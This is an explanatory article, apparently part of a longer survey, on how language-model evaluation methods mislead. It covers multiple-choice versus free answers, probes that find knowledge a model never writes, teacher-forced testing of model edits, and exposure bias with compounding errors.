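Some of the 19 percent must be lucky guesses, since guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. But luck doesn't explain why the loss was greatest when a model had to say when something happened. In one recording, the first customer testimonial begins at 08:12. All five models picked that time from the list. Without the list, they answered 04:55, 08:44, 01:14, 08:31 and 05:28. Two of them even quoted the testimonial's opening sentence.

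The reverse also happened. On one question about the main point of a recording, all five models gave the correct answer in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given a list of options.

The order of the models changed too. With multiple-choice options, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 72.3 percent right and Gemini 3 Flash got 66.3 percent. On free answers, Gemini 3 Flash had the higher average score, at 54.6 percent to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49.4.

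Giving models answer options to choose from doesn't always raise their accuracy. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, let six models revise their answers several times. Accuracy with options was higher on a test of what pronouns refer to, but lower on a subset of TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are meant to be tempting.

### Correct answers that the model never writes

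A model might also contain information that shows up in neither its choices nor its free answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author.

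For each question, the model wrote one answer by greedy decoding and another 1,000 by sampling at a temperature of 1. A second language model marked each answer as correct or incorrect. If the samples did not include the dataset's true answer, Gekhman and colleagues added it.

They then scored every answer on the list in several ways and counted the pairs in which each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. This tests discrimination among many answers, most of them the model's own mistakes. Two methods used the probability that the model would write the answer, one with length normalisation and one without. Another showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of "True" as the score.

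The last method was a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input while the model processes a question and an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions to tell correct from incorrect answers. The probe is separate from the model, and its score is not a probability that the model assigns to a text.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 gave these scores:

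| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

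The model occasionally wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, even though the probe scored "Volvo Buses" far above everything else.

The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any other method, for every model and every type of question. On average, it ranked 40 percent more pairs correctly than the best other method, but this lead was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. (If the best other method ranked half the pairs correctly, a 57 percent lead would mean that the probe ranked 78.5 percent correctly.) Because the lead varied so much among three models of similar size, we can't assume a particular gap for a fourth.

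For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the model did not produce the true answer in any sample, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. The figure was 7.2 percent under a stricter definition that also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1 percent.

In this experiment, the correct answers that the model never generated also had low likelihood scores. An answer with a probability of 0.3 percent has only a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, so nearly all the answers that never appeared must have had very low probabilities. When Gekhman and colleagues ranked the answers by the model's likelihood, adding the missing true answer never produced a perfect ranking where there had been none. Only the probe ranked these answers first, so the experiment does not show that models give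 the right answer the highest likelihood and then write another.

The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts itself or to merely favour unusual answers, because of how it was trained. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the training data. For correct examples, they mostly used answers that the model gives by greedy decoding, and they sampled the incorrect ones at a high temperature. If anything, this should teach the probe to distrust unusual answers.

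The method that asks for "True" uses only the model's output, and in every setting it ranked answers better than the probability of writing them did. Llama's gap was small because this method did well on that model. The probe's lead over the two methods based on the probability of writing the answer was considerably larger. So these models could often recognise a correct answer even though they were unlikely to write it.

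Using this is harder than detecting it. On average, greedy decoding answered 21.2 percent of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3 percent, and choosing by the probe raised it to 23.7 percent. The probe would have reached 32.0 percent if the true answer had been added to the samples, but a deployed system doesn't have the true answer to add.

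### Knowledge or behaviour?

Linguists have long distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says. People make slips of the tongue in constructions they have mastered. Hu and Levy suggest that a similar distinction may apply to language models. If so, a poor answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

They compared two ways of testing the same thing. The direct way is to compare the probabilities the model gives "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The other way is to ask the model about the sentence, for example by quoting its beginning and adding "What word is most likely to come next?" A model that answered such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways. But a model could learn the grammar without learning to answer questions about it.

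The experiments used three versions of Flan-T5 and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing whether an archer released an "arrow" or an "interview", and choosing between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Measuring probabilities directly generally gave results similar to or better than prompting. The less a prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements.

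This weakens some well-known criticisms of language models. Hu and Levy cite one study that prompted GPT-3 to judge rare constructions and another that asked ChatGPT to compare two sentences. Both drew broad negative conclusions about what such models understand or can explain about human language. But a model may fail such questions because it hasn't learned the grammar or because it has trouble judging grammar when asked, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

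The argument has less force against free generation. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities that models assign to text with the probabilities they assign to judgements about text, such as "Yes" after a question about a sentence. They did not examine what the models write when nobody asks about grammar. The analogy with human speakers is also weaker for free generation, because a speaker who makes a slip may have been tired or distracted, while a sampled text reflects the probabilities that the model assigns.

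Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method, so Gemma "knows" the manufacturer of the Volvo B58 bus perfectly by the probe and poorly by its own likelihood. A person who asks the model about the bus will usually get the answer "BMW". The probe's result is more interesting to someone who wants to understand what training has stored in a network. It also matters for safety, since Gekhman and colleagues point out that hidden information might surface unexpectedly.

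A claim about what a model has learned can therefore rest on probabilities, or even on a probe, as long as the writer states the method. A claim about what users will read needs text generated from prompts and settings like those in use. Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing the test that matches the application. Scoring is the matching test for some applications, such as a speech recogniser that proposes several transcripts of a recording and uses a language model only to rank them.

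## Why did edits to model knowledge look almost perfect under teacher forcing?

Edits to model knowledge looked almost perfect because the usual test fed the model the correct answer as it answered and ignored anything it would have written afterwards. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) retested six editing methods. Average success on their question set was 95.6 percent under the usual test and 38.9 percent under ordinary question answering.

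*Model editing* means changing one fact stored in a language model without retraining the whole model. For example, if a model gives the wrong answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?", an editing method changes the model so that it answers "Horacio Coppola". The model should also give the new answer when the question is worded differently, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and unrelated facts should stay the same. Some methods, such as FT-M, train part of the network on the new answer. ROME and MEMIT first locate the layers that matter most for retrieving the fact, then change the weights there. GRACE and WISE keep the new facts in a separate memory.

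### How the usual test worked

The tester gives the edited model the question and the target answer. At each position in the answer, a program checks whether the model's most probable token matches the target token. The score is the share of positions where they match.

Teacher forcing can hide a failed edit. In this example, "Horacio" and "Coppola" count as one token each. If the edit failed, the model would answer "Walter Peterhans", the name of Stern's photography teacher.

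1. After the question, the model's most probable token is "Walter". The target is "Horacio", so this is a miss.
2. The program puts "Horacio" in the prefix anyway. The most probable next token is now "Coppola", which is a match.
3. The target has no more tokens, so the test ends. The score is 50 percent.

A user would have read the wrong name. The match on "Coppola" is also weak evidence that the edit worked, because the word may be easy to guess after "Horacio".

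Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how much such guessing helps. After "Massachusetts", for instance, "Institute of Technology" is likely whatever the question was. They tested an unedited Llama-3 model with eight billion parameters on 2,000 questions. On about two thirds of them, the model's own answer disagreed with the reference, yet under teacher forcing it still predicted 37.6 percent of the answer tokens correctly. That was only three points below the 40.6 percent it got on the questions where it agreed with the reference.

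But leaked tokens alone cannot explain near-perfect scores. If the model's most probable token is right at every position, greedy decoding from the same prompt will write the same answer. Once the model picks "Horacio", its prefix matches the reference, so it then picks "Coppola". Teacher forcing therefore raises the score only on answers with at least one wrong token. If all answers have five tokens, an average score of 95.6 percent means that at most 22 percent of them contain a wrong token, so a fall to 38.9 percent must have other causes too.

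### Old questions, new test

Yang and colleagues built their question set, QAEdit, from three existing collections of factual questions. They tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, which left between 10,000 and 13,000 per model. The models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each edit started from the original model, so earlier edits could not interfere. The two tests differed in four ways:

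| | Usual editing test | Ordinary question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | A short instruction and the question |
| Prefix | The target's tokens | The model's own tokens |
| End of the answer | At the target's length | At a full stop, line break or end marker |
| Score | Share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong |

Average success also fell on two established sets, from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main problem.

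The usual test also hid large differences between methods. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8B, GRACE scored 99.9 percent and ROME 98.7 percent on the usual test, but under ordinary question answering GRACE scored 1.8 percent and ROME 69.1 percent.

### Leaked length and leaked tokens

To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues varied the four parts in controlled runs on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 of the questions. (MEND, the sixth method, does not work with this model.) Put in order, the runs lead from the old test to the new one, with each row adding one change to the row above:

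| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model generates its own prefix | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Answer ends naturally | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

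Excluding GRACE, the average falls from 96 to 43 percent. Letting the output end naturally accounts for about 25 points of the drop, generation for 15, the judge for 8 and the instruction for 6. So the leaked answer length was the biggest source of inflation, though the leaked tokens also mattered.

The effect of each part depends on the others. When the prompt was the question alone, without the instruction, replacing teacher forcing with generation did not lower FT-M's score, because FT-M had made no errors for teacher forcing to correct. ROME lost less than two points and WISE lost 14. Letting the answers end naturally then lowered FT-M from 100 to 20.2 percent and ROME from 95.4 to 47.8 percent. Nearly all the inflation with this prompt therefore came from answer length.

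The edited models often wrote the right answer and then kept writing. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, a model gave the target, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". When answers ended naturally, FT-M scored 52.8 percent with an instruction in the prompt and 20.2 percent without it, so the instruction seems to help with stopping.

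The judge is told to mark a repeated correct answer as incorrect, although someone who reads Röntgen's name three times has still learned who won the prize. An answer that goes on to contradict itself is a more serious failure. A stricter or looser marking rule would change the 20.2 percent figure, perhaps by a lot.

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text after the right answer, but their own controlled runs suggest that GRACE failed because of the instruction in the prompt. When its answers were cut at the target's length, only 0.3 percent were right with the instruction, compared with 99.2 percent without it. GRACE looks up its edits by the model's internal state, so it probably failed to find the new fact once the prompt changed.

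### Generation as the main test

Several later papers on editing methods changed their tests. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used the protocol from the Mirage study for their main results and moved the teacher-forced scores to an appendix. They put 3,000 facts into an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. Several older methods did well under teacher forcing but failed when the model had to generate. MEMIT, for example, answered 0.1 percent of the ZsRE questions correctly. The edits also badly damaged the model's general abilities, reducing its score on school mathematics problems from 73.5 percent to zero. A damaged model may still rank the right next token first when a program keeps supplying the right prefix, even though it can't write a usable answer.

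Scores on a generation test can still depend on the prompt. One fine-tuning method in the same comparison scored 69.5 percent with a question-answering prompt and 25.2 percent without it.

Switching from teacher forcing to generation can reverse the ranking of two editing methods. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report both measures and call generation a "core metric". In their generation test, the model writes up to 16 tokens and passes if the target appears anywhere among them. After a long series of edits to Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier method called AlphaEdit scored 98.6 percent under teacher forcing but 20.1 percent when generating. Their own method, GLIME, scored 95.8 percent under teacher forcing and 77.2 percent when generating. The generation test also put the question in a chat format that the edits had not used, so the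 two tests differ in more than whether the model is given the correct prefix.

Teacher forcing can also give the lower score. On reworded questions, GLIME scored 71.6 percent under teacher forcing and 81.2 percent when generating. One edit in the dataset makes Indonesia the country where jazz was created. If the model answers "Jazz was created in Indonesia", it passes the generation test, but under teacher forcing its first token counts as wrong because the target begins with "Indonesia".

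*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) grades the edited model's answers from 0 to 5 with a language model, which can take the whole response into account. In one example that scored 0, the model stated the edited fact, then took it back and answered from its original knowledge. A test that checked only the first few words would have counted this answer as a success.

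### Do edits replace the old fact?

A model that writes the new answer may still favour the old one in other settings. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored the same edits in several ways. They also gave the model a multiple-choice question whose options included its old answer and the new one:

| Method | Teacher forcing | Generated, exact match | Generated, judged | Chose the new answer |
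|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 37.3% |

The unedited model already scored 45.7 percent under teacher forcing, so much of each edited model's score may not come from the edit. RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model much more likely to write the new answer but only slightly more likely to choose it from a list. Gu and colleagues call this *surface compliance* and conclude that such edits do not really change what the model has stored. That conclusion may be too strong, since unedited models also often choose one answer from a list and write another. The comparison still shows that an edit can work in one format and mostly fail in another.

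Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion, at least for ROME and MEMIT. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that sets a small share of the edited weights to zero. The mask contains no information about the facts in edits it was not trained on, so if those edits had erased the old facts, applying the mask should not bring them back. But on such edits, the old answer became more probable than the new one in 68 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and method.

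That compares only two answers, and a third could still have ranked first, so Holmov and colleagues also checked the edited model's most probable next token. It matched the original model's in 60 to 78 percent of cases. They conclude that these edits suppress the old fact without overwriting it.

Simple changes to the question expose other weaknesses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested failed on such negated prompts. This problem is separate from teacher forcing, and a test in which the model generates answers only to the original question would miss it too.

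### Side effects that the old test missed

Researchers also used teacher forcing to check that an edit had not changed other facts. They scored the edited model on unrelated questions and took a steady score as a sign that little had changed. Since an unedited model can predict over a third of the tokens correctly without knowing the answers, a steady score may be very weak evidence that the model still knows those facts.

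Liu and colleagues proposed comparing the model with itself before and after editing, with no reference answer. Their program takes the k most probable next tokens after the question from each version of the model. If A is the set before editing and B the set after, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / k

With k = 1, this simply shows whether the most probable next token is still the same.

They tried this on MEMIT, which has a setting that controls how strongly it protects unrelated knowledge. When they weakened the protection 10,000-fold, the share of questions with an unchanged top token fell from 82.6 to 29.4 percent. The teacher-forced score stayed between 39.4 and 43.4 percent throughout, compared with 38.5 percent for the unedited model, so by that measure the edits had slightly improved the unrelated knowledge.

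RLEdit is a more extreme case. The edited model kept the same top token for fewer than 2 percent of unrelated questions, yet its teacher-forced score was only two points below the unedited model's. The new measure is also limited, because it covers only the first token after the question. A harmless change of opening word lowers the overlap, and an error later in the answer does not affect it.

### What still speaks for teacher forcing

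Teacher forcing is fast, and Ikram and colleagues say earlier work relied on it because generation takes a lot of computation. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on measuring how much a changed model has drifted from the original, reports timings for both methods on 256 school mathematics problems. Scoring the reference answers took 8.9 seconds and generating answers took 556.7 seconds, at least 62.6 times as long. Teacher forcing saves less time when testing edits, because their targets usually have fewer than five tokens, unless the tester lets the model write a long response.

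With teacher forcing, researchers also don't have to decide whether a differently worded answer is right. Gu and colleagues note that exact matching of generated text penalises synonyms and differences in format, while judges are expensive and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. But fixing the answer's wording in advance doesn't solve the problem. A model that would have answered "MIT" still misses the first token of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and then gets credit for later tokens it would not have written.

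The tester could remove both leaks and keep the test fast by counting an answer as correct only if every token in it is the model's most probable one, and by adding an end marker to the target. A pass would then mean, by the argument about "Horacio Coppola", that greedy decoding from the same prompt writes exactly this answer and stops. This test would suit answers with a fixed form, such as a label or a date in a set format, but it would be far too strict for ordinary questions. Even without the end marker, the unedited Llama-3 model passed such an all-tokens test on only 0.5 percent of the questions where its own answer agreed with the reference.

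## Do errors grow when a model continues from its own output?

Errors can grow when a model continues from its own output. In theory the effect can be small or large, and experiments have found both. When a model trained on Wikipedia continued its own text instead of a person's, the quality of the continuation fell by about 1 percent or less. A model that removes noise from speech got about twice as many words wrong when it relied on its own earlier output.

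### What a one percent error rate implies

Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1 percent of tokens. If the mistakes are independent and the model never repairs one, a 100-token output is flawless with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. For 500 tokens, the figure is 0.7 percent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (*Autoregressive* models generate each token from the ones before it.)

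Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more cheerful conclusion from the same arithmetic. If p is the probability of getting one step right, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after this many steps:

ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, independently of the other steps, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With p = 0.999, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, about ten times as many, although an improvement of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test of single steps.

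In both versions of the argument, the number of mistakes grows only because there are more tokens. The 37 percent would be the same if a program supplied the reference prefix at every step, so neither version involves exposure bias. Exposure bias does harm only if one mistake makes later ones more likely.

### When one mistake leads to others

Researchers in *imitation learning*, which trains programs to copy an expert's actions, have long studied this problem. Suppose a program learns to steer in a racing game from recordings of a good player. The player stays in the middle of the track, so the recordings don't show how to get back from the edge. If a small mistake takes the program to the edge, it is in a situation it wasn't trained on and is likely to make another mistake.

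A language model trained with teacher forcing is in a similar position, with the prefix as its situation and the next token as its action. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is equivalent to *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the program trains only on recordings of the expert.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the consequences can be. Let e be the program's error rate in the situations that the expert gets into, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. The extra cost can then be of the order of eT². A mistake at the first step may spoil all T steps, a mistake at the second may spoil T − 1, and so on. If the chance of a first mistake is at most e at each step, the expected damage is at most

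e · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2

If the program recovered from every mistake at once, the cost would be only eT. For an error rate of 0.001, the expected number of wrong steps is as follows:

| Length T | Every mistake repaired at once | No mistake ever repaired | Upper bound eT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

Without repair, doubling the length almost quadruples the damage.

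Growth of this kind can really happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹] / (4e) + 1/2

The formula fits a string of zeros and ones in which each symbol depends on the one before. One slip inverts every symbol after it until another slip inverts them back. If the model slips with probability e = 0.01 at each symbol and the string has T = 100 symbols, it gets about 29 symbols wrong on average, compared with one when it is tested on reference prefixes.

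In many tasks, mistakes do less harm. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss is then at most uTe, provided that e is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into. In the racing game, u is small if a good driver can return to the middle of the track within seconds, but large if the car can fall off a cliff.

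### Asking the expert about the program's own mistakes

Recordings of the expert neither reveal that error rate nor do much to lower it. The algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), therefore collects corrections:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns from the recordings.
2. The program performs the task itself and gets into situations of its own making.
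3. For each of these situations, the expert states the right action.
4. The program trains again on the old recordings and the new corrections together.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat several times, and the researchers keep the version that does best in a validation test.

In the early rounds, the expert may also take over the controls part of the time, because a poor program would otherwise spend much of its practice in situations that a better one never reaches. With enough rounds, at least one version comes close to the lowest error rate that any program of its type could achieve on the collected situations, so the uTe bound applies. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

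For text, the third step is the hard one, because a reference translation only shows how to continue its own opening. Someone would have to write a new continuation for each opening the model generates. A stronger language model can do this instead, which is the idea behind on-policy distillation.

### Why teacher forcing may do better than the bound suggests

The eT² bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) ask how much worse than an expert a program performs after learning from n recordings of that expert. Their answer is much more favourable to teacher forcing.

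Whether errors grow depends on the training objective. Teacher forcing normally uses the *log loss*, the negative log-probability of the correct token. These losses add up to the negative log-probability of the whole output, so a model trained one token at a time on reference prefixes is still fitting a distribution over whole outputs, the same one that plain sampling draws from. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point and concludes that we should not simply call the objective biased.

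Foster and colleagues bound the distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole sequences. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

log N / n

where N is the number of candidate models that training could choose from. The length T does not appear.

If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. With 22,000 candidates (log N is about 10) and 10,000 recordings, the limit is on the order of one in a thousand, whether the sequence has 100 steps or 10,000. If each of the T steps is worth one point, a departure loses at most T points, so the expected loss grows with T rather than T².

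The result comes with conditions:

- One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly.
- The same parameters must serve at every step, as they do in a language model. If each step had its own, a factor of T would return.
- The log loss matters. Foster and colleagues show that the usual analysis cannot give this result for training that merely counts wrong choices.
- The jump from T² to T holds for an expert who never varies. Human writers do vary, and for such experts T² can be unavoidable when every step counts, unless mistakes are recoverable.

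Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The learner's loss, as a share of the total reward available, did not rise as the task got longer. Length also made little difference in simplified experiments with text, though those results were less clear.

Language models probably fail the first condition. A person who writes a text draws on knowledge and intentions that the model has no access to, so no setting of its parameters will reproduce the person's choices exactly. Some error rate e remains no matter how many recordings the model is trained on, and the eT² argument applies again. The log loss also does not penalize errors after prefixes that people never write.

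*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) covers the case where the learner cannot match the expert, and treats quadratically compounding errors as a serious obstacle to learning from recordings alone. Foster and colleagues partly extend their main results to this case but leave a thorough study of it to others.

The theory doesn't settle how much errors grow in real language models, because that depends on how closely the models match the text they imitate and how well they recover from mistakes.

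### Swapping the prefix

A direct test compares what a model writes after a human-written prefix with what it writes after a prefix of its own. He et al. ran this test on a 16-layer transformer they had trained on Wikipedia. Each text began with 20 tokens of a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens from either the article or the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens by plain sampling.

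They scored these continuations with BLEU and several similar measures, then divided the score after human prefixes by the score after the model's own prefixes. If exposure bias were serious, the ratio would be well above 1 and would grow with prefix length. It stayed between 0.998 and 1.008, with no clear growth on most measures.

He and colleagues damaged some human-written prefixes to check that a bad prefix could lower the score at all. Replacing 30 percent of the tokens with random ones lowered the score by about 10 percent. Shuffling the words lowered it by 6 percent for 20-token prefixes and 9 percent for 60-token prefixes. But the model recovered as it wrote, and the shuffled words affected its text less the further it got past them. The model's own prefixes seem to differ from human ones far less than these damaged prefixes do.

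Human raters found little difference either. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of the text 3.61 on average after 60-token human prefixes and 3.59 after model prefixes of the same length. For how well the text fit what came before, the averages were 3.93 and 3.80. This gap in fit was about the same at every prefix length, and some of it is to be expected because the model's prefixes were themselves somewhat worse to continue.

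BLEU doesn't measure whether a continuation suits its prefix, so He and colleagues also compared next-token probabilities with the true ones. Because the true probabilities for human text are unknown, they used one trained model in place of a human author and trained a smaller model on the text it generated. They then divided the smaller model's average error after its own prefixes by its average error after prefixes written by the first model.

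A toy case shows how this ratio could be large. Suppose texts begin with A or B equally often, and the model's next-token probabilities are off by 0.4 after A and exactly right after B. Its average error after the author's prefixes is 0.2. If the model itself begins with A 90 percent of the time, its average error after its own prefixes is 0.36, and the ratio is 1.8. He and colleagues think teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model tends to predict best after the prefixes it has seen most often, and it also generates those most often.

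The measured ratios were between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not grow. For shuffled prefixes, one version of the ratio was almost 1.9.

These results are reassuring for short passages, but a model that is poor after every prefix can also have a ratio near 1, and the smaller model was far from matching its author. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignored the prefix altogether would easily pass the test. Their longest prefixes were about 100 tokens, which is only a paragraph.

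### Excess accumulated error

Over longer passages, Arora and colleagues found much larger effects, also with Wikipedia articles. Their measure, *excess accumulated error*, compares the total error on the model's own prefixes with the total one would expect if errors did not accumulate. The error at each token is the average of

log (true probability / model's probability)

over the possible next tokens, weighted by their true probabilities. Let e be the average error per token after human prefixes, and let R be the total error over l tokens after the model's own. Then

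excess = (R − l·e) / (l·e) × 100 percent

For example, if e is 0.1, a 100-token text should have a total error of 10. If the total is 14 on the model's own text, the excess is 40 percent.

The researchers tested the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Another copy of GPT-2, which they had trained further on Wikipedia, supplied the "true" probabilities. The tested model continued 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens.

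| Decoding | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam of 5 | 70% | 0.81 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. In one greedy continuation, the model kept repeating that the British and Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December.

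Perplexity did not reveal the problem. Log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error after human prefixes, as expected because both use the reference text. Its correlation with the average error on the model's own text was only 0.40.

Arora and colleagues take the differences between decoders as evidence that exposure bias causes the repetition. But the greedy and beam figures are hard to interpret, because these decoders always search for probable text, so their output is unlike a typical sample. In the earlier coin example, even a perfect model would produce a hundred heads with these decoders. Plain sampling avoids this problem, so its 39 percent is the fairest figure to compare with the results of He and colleagues.

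The effect that Arora and colleagues measured is still far larger than the 1 to 3 percent that He and colleagues found. One reason may be length, since errors could build up over as many as 512 tokens. The training data may also matter. He and colleagues tested models on the kind of text they had learned from, while Arora and colleagues compared a general GPT-2 with a Wikipedia specialist. An opening from real text prompts GPT-2 to write like an encyclopedia, but the model may drift towards another style as it continues from its own sentences, and that drift would count as error when measured against the specialist. The logarithm in Arora and colleagues' measure also has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability can add a great deal, whereas the distances that He and colleagues used cannot exceed 1.

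Researchers still use measures of this kind. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) plots exposure bias against output length for a small model that learned to imitate a larger one. It reports that the bias is lower when the small model also learns to match the larger one's internal layers.

### Hallucinations on unfamiliar text

A translation model can always use the source sentence to correct its output, a safeguard that free writing lacks. This safeguard can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on medical texts, then tested them on medical, legal and computing texts, the Koran, and subtitles.

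Two annotators looked for *hallucinations*, translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They found them in 1 to 2 percent of the medical translations and 33 to 35 percent of the others. One system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". It also translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet.

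To find out how this happens, Wang and Sennrich scored both the correct translations and random medical sentences of the same length as translations of the unfamiliar sentences. The correct translations were clearly more probable only in the first few tokens. After that, the tokens of both were about equally probable. So once a system has written "Do not drive", the source does little to stop it from continuing with "or use machines". On medical texts, the correct translation had a much larger advantage in the first few tokens, so a hallucination was unlikely to stay in the beam.

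This also helps explain why wide beams can hurt. A wide beam is more likely to keep a hallucination past its improbable start, just as it kept the copied source sentences that Ott and colleagues studied. These are the results on unfamiliar text for a system trained with label smoothing:

| Beam width | Hallucinations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 10.6 |
| 4 | 33% | 11.2 |
| 50 | 39% | 9.4 |

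A beam of four raised the BLEU score and the number of hallucinations together, so BLEU alone would have hidden the harm.

Wang and Sennrich then trained the system further on its own sampled translations, a method called minimum risk training. With a beam of four, hallucinations fell from 33 to 26 percent. The BLEU score on medical texts barely changed (58.9 before and 58.8 after), so a test on those texts alone would have made exposure bias look harmless. Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is partly to blame for the hallucinations. The evidence is suggestive, but the new training also rewarded whole translations for resembling the reference, which could have reduced hallucinations for other reasons.

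### Long tasks and earlier mistakes

In the experiments described so far, it was often unclear which tokens were mistakes. Sinha and colleagues chose a task in which every step is either right or wrong. The prompt lists many five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word and has to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so its length is the only real difficulty.

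All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy fell as the task went on; if it had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5 percent per turn. Carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the fall, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before.

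The decline might have come from the longer prompt or from the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

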